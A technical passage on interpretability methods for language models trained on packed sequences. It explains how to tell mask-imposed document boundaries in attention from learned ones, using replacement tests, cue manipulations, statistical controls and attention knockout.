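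The next step is to save the attention scores just before and just after the program applies the mask. With a document mask, a token in the earlier document might have an ordinary score, such as 1.3, which the mask turns into minus infinity. If the model has learned to block attention to that token, the score is already far below the others and the masking step does not change it. A mask can also cover a block that the model would have produced anyway.

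Saving the scores usually means replacing the model's attention code, which can introduce errors. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) tested its replacement on 48 inputs. The replacement's logits differed from the original model's by at most 0.00006, and the two versions gave the same answer every time.

### Comparing heads and layers

A program normally applies one document mask to all heads and layers, so block edges fall on the same tokens in all of them. A learned pattern can vary between heads and change during training. In Liu's model, only nine of the 144 heads met the definition of a document head, and one that met it partway through training no longer did at the end.

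An imposed pattern can still vary between layers, because some models use different masks in different layers. The model that Khan and colleagues studied lets tokens attend to the whole input in every third layer and only to nearby tokens in the others, so layers should be compared with others of the same type. A learned pattern can also be the same in every head of a layer. In Selective Attention, a method Liu describes, one head learns which earlier tokens to suppress, and the model applies the result to all heads in that layer.

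### Replacing the earlier document

Suppose document *B* follows document *A* in a packed sequence. The test runs the model on this sequence, replaces *A* with an unrelated text *A′* that has the same number of tokens, and runs the model again. One measure of how much the predictions change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{A}\,\|\,p_t^{A'}\big)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in *B*, and $p_t^{A}$ is the model's probability distribution for what follows the *t*-th token of *B* when *A* comes first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The sum leaves out the prediction of *B*'s first token, because the model makes that prediction at the separator, which may attend to *A* even under a correct mask.

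Under a strict document mask, Δ is zero apart from numerical noise. Running the same input twice measures that noise. Under a causal mask alone, Δ is above zero even if the model has learned a strong boundary because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the softmax cannot completely disconnect two tokens that the mask allows to interact.

The length of *A* has to stay fixed because changing it gives *B* different position numbers, unless positions restart at each document, and this can change the outputs even under a perfect mask. A different length can also make the kernel split *B* into different tiles and add numbers in another order. Without a document mask, it also changes how many tokens *B* can attend to, which mixes the effect of length with that of content. Replacing the token IDs directly is safest, because two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

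The replacement should also be very different from the original, for example computer code instead of a news article, because two similar texts might lead to nearly the same predictions even without a mask. A one-word change is a weaker test, and its effect depends on the attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B much more when the start token was missing.

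The equal-length replacement follows from how masks work and is a stricter version of the check by Kumaresan and colleagues, who compared a document on its own with the same document after another one. In *Right Reset*, Vegeto (2026) describes a related test that removes all the earlier text, reprocesses the next 24 tokens with their original position numbers, and compares the model's internal vectors before and after the removal. Renumbering the remaining tokens gave equivalent results in Qwen2.5, as expected with RoPE.

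In a causal model, removal changes more than replacement does, because the first remaining token becomes the first in the sequence and can act as a new attention sink. Vegeto excludes this token from the comparison by default, but the new sink can still affect later tokens.

### When outputs differ despite a mask

A mismatch can occur even with the attention mask in place, because information can also pass between documents through recurrent layers and short convolutions. A less obvious route is through mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Some programs limit how many tokens an expert can process. If tokens from the earlier document fill an expert, it may not process a token from the later document, which changes that token's output. Other sequences in the same batch can have the same effect. Repeating the test with a limit high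 enough that no tokens are dropped shows whether this is the cause.

Comparing the two runs layer by layer also helps. With a correct document mask, the later document's vectors should match until the first layer that lets information cross from the earlier document. At that layer, a convolution changes only the first few tokens of the later document, a recurrent state can change all of them, and an expert that has reached capacity changes scattered tokens. Later attention layers spread the difference within the document. These patterns follow from how the layers work, but the sources discussed here don't test them on packed sequences.

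### Removing the viewing mask

The next test is to recompute the map with only a causal mask. The positions and attention code should stay the same. Passing the mask explicitly prevents the software from adding document boundaries automatically.

If the blocks came only from the viewing mask, the earlier document receives attention once that mask is removed. The saved scores are enough to check this in the first layer, but later layers need a new run.

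If the blocks remain, the model produces them. This doesn't show how it was trained, since in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with a document mask gave less attention to unrelated text than the models trained without one.

### Changing one cue at a time

Once the document mask is removed, the pattern might depend on the separator, a change in content, or distance alone. This table gives the expected results for each explanation. The "document mask" column shows results with the mask still on and using stored boundaries, and the other columns show results with only a causal mask.

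| Change | Document mask | Model uses the separator | Model uses the content | Heads favour recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the separator | Blocks stay | Blocks weaken | Blocks stay | Little change |
| Insert a false separator inside a document | No new edge | New edge | No new edge | Little change |
| Pack two halves of one document as if they were separate | Blocks stay | Blocks stay | Blocks disappear | Little change |
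| Pack two related documents | Blocks stay | Blocks stay | Blocks weaken | Little change |
| Restart the positions | Only rounding changes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Attention spreads to earlier documents |

Packing two halves of one document as if they were separate documents changes only the relation between the texts, because the separator and the stored boundary stay in place. Inserting a false separator within a document adds a cue without a stored boundary. However, if the software infers boundaries from separators, the false separator also creates a real mask edge, which appears in every attention head.

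Deleting or inserting a token shifts every later token by one position. Replacing a token avoids this. Researchers can replace the separator with a newline, or replace a newline inside a document with an end-of-text token.

RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between positions, so restarting positions in each document can make tokens in different documents appear equally close. In "The cat sat", "Prices rose", "Add two eggs", the words "cat", "rose" and "two" all get position 1 after a restart, and "eggs" gets position 2. At "eggs", a head that uses only distance to find the previous token would attend equally to "cat", "rose" and "two". In a longer attention map, this would appear as extra diagonal lines in the areas where tokens in one document attend to another. The behaviour of other heads is hard to predict, since restarting can also reverse the apparent order of tokens.

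### Which of these cue tests have been published?

Published experiments cover only part of the table. Zhao and colleagues ran the one closest to the test that deletes the separator. They replaced the separator instead, which increased cross-document attention only slightly.

In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a false separator. They gave language models long lists of numbers and replaced some of the delimiters with newlines, keeping the number of tokens the same. The newlines received more attention than the delimiters they replaced, and attention between segments fell.

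Their explanation is that a newline with a high score increases the softmax denominator, which lowers the weights of tokens in earlier segments. But a larger denominator lowers all the other weights by the same factor, including those in the current segment. Suppose a token can attend to three earlier tokens, a delimiter and two tokens in its own segment, all with a score of 0. If a newline with a score of 2 replaces the delimiter, the weights are:

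| | Three earlier tokens | Delimiter or newline | Two tokens in own segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delimiter | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Newline | 24% | 60% | 16% |

Attention to the earlier segment falls by half, but the ratio of attention between the two segments is still three to two. Lower attention across a separator therefore does not by itself show that the model recognises a boundary. The earlier segment's share of attention must also fall when attention to the separator is excluded.

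Vegeto provides evidence that models can respond to content without a separator. The test joined three to six similar records, such as biomedical abstracts, with a single space between them, and looked for places where removing the earlier text made little difference to the next tokens. With Qwen3-4B, this removal test recovered 47.7% of the records almost intact. A method that compares the meaning of the text on each side recovered 25.9%, and the best scoring method that used the same model without removing text recovered 19.0%. In one example, the removal test missed both joins between three related cancer records, consistent with the table's prediction for content cues.

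The predictions for the tests with two halves of one document and with restarted positions follow from the mechanism, but such predictions can easily be wrong. Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before their experiments, and nine of the 12 they could score failed.

### Controls

An attention share needs a baseline, such as even attention, and should exclude the first token of the sequence and the separator. The test also needs many pairs of documents because tokens in the same pair are not independent, so 4,000 tokens from one pair provide much less evidence than 4,000 pairs. Placing each document first once and second once helps separate the effect of position from that of content.

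Results for individual heads show more than averages do, but with hundreds of heads, some will seem to respond to boundaries by chance. Researchers can guard against this by selecting heads on one set of documents and testing them on another. Khan and colleagues selected heads using some types of questions, tested them on others, and compared them with random heads. Disabling the 40 heads with the largest effect lowered the rate of the behaviour they were studying from 75.0% to 40.6% on new question types, while disabling 40 random heads lowered it only to 70.0%. Disabling the selected heads also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 74.7%, so those heads mattered for other things too.

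The control that requires the most compute is training a second model on the same documents with the other mask. If both models show the same pattern under a causal viewing mask, the pattern can arise without training on cross-document attention. Zhao and colleagues trained models that allow this comparison. Smaller models can also be used. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that training a 120-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens took up to 24 hours on one H100 GPU.

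### Low attention weight does not mean low influence

All these attention measurements leave out the length of the value vectors. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a value vector of length 0.02 contributes a vector of length 0.01, while a weight of only 0.05 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.1.

Information can also travel through other tokens. Suppose that in the second layer, "eggs" gives no attention to the first two documents but 0.4 of its attention to "Add". If "Add" gave 0.5 of its attention to "rose" in the first layer, "eggs" still receives some information about "rose". The product of the weights along this path is 0.2, even though the second-layer row for "eggs" has zero weight on the first two documents.

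*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* gives an upper limit on this kind of influence. With token *i* as the later token and *j* as the earlier one, it is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar a^{(L)}_{i\,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1 j}$$

The left side measures how strongly a small change in token *j*'s input vector affects token *i* after *L* layers. The sum covers every path from *j* to *i*, and each $\bar a$ adds up the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for information that stays with the same token. *C* is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Under a document mask, every path between documents contains a step that the mask blocks, so the sum is zero. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out token *j*'s effect on them.

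Khan and colleagues measured how far attention and influence can differ. Their model, Laya, chooses between answer options, each with a short name and a description. A marker token before each option collects the information used to score it. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of the model still followed the correct name in 66.9% of cases.

Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of the model's 28 layers lowered the rate to 16.2% but hardly changed accuracy with the original names. Attention to the name averaged only 12.3% in the six layers where it was highest. Attention to the question averaged 27.4% in the middle layers, yet blocking it in any four-layer window changed the rate by at most 2.8 points.

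Across windows of four layers, attention to the name correlated with the effect of blocking it (0.73), although there were only 13 windows and they overlapped. But attention to the name did not correlate with the effect of disabling individual heads (0.01 across 448 heads).

Vegeto found a similar gap when choosing text boundaries. In Qwen3-4B, low attention from later tokens to the earlier text was a much weaker guide to the effect of removing that text than a comparison of the model's internal vectors, with average separations of 0.09 and 0.40 respectively. The test somewhat favours the vectors, because the vector method and the measure of success both rely on removing the earlier text. The gap also varied between models and was inconclusive in Gemma 4 E4B.

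### Blocking attention to measure influence

Researchers can measure influence directly by blocking attention between chosen tokens and seeing how the output changes. Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, in 2023. Blocking one layer is often not enough, because information may pass through another. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore blocks windows of several layers and also all layers at once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocks the final two layers for a similar reason.

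Information can still pass indirectly between tokens when direct attention between them is blocked in every layer. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes how, in models that process images and text, generated words can receive visual information through the question even when they cannot attend to the image. Khan and colleagues blocked their markers from attending to the source text in all 28 layers, and accuracy stayed at 90.3%. The information may have reached the markers through the option names and descriptions, or in two additional layers at the end of the model.

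Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, blocked attention in three models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. The query and the passage share one input, with a separator after each. When passage tokens could not attend to each other in any layer, the rankings got worse but stayed far better than random, possibly because information still moved between passage tokens through the query.

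In these experiments, the researchers set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax, so blocked tokens could still affect the result. In the MiniLM model, the token that produces the final score could attend only to itself in every layer, yet the model kept about 80% of its original performance. Vast and colleagues attribute this to an information leak. Suppose the exponential of the token's attention score for itself is 1, and the exponentials of the blocked attention scores add up to 1 for one passage and 9 for another. The token's weight on itself is then 0.5 for the first passage and 0.1 for the second, and the model can use that difference. Setting the blocked scores to minus infinity before the softmax, as Khan and colleagues did, makes the weight 1 in both cases.

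The same method can be used on packed sequences. Blocking all attention from the later document to the earlier one, in every layer, is the same as adding a document mask when inspecting the model. If the loss on the later document hardly changes, the model was making little use of the earlier one, whatever the attention map looks like. Leaving the first token of the sequence visible would preserve the attention sink while letting through only that token's own content. This use of knockout is inferred from how the method works, as the blocking studies above did not use packed documents.

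Attention knockout does not block information carried by recurrent layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that blocking information between two particular tokens in Mamba is difficult, because the convolution and the recurrent state both carry it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba's layers. For models that combine attention with recurrent layers, replacing the earlier document is simpler, because it detects information that arrives by any route.
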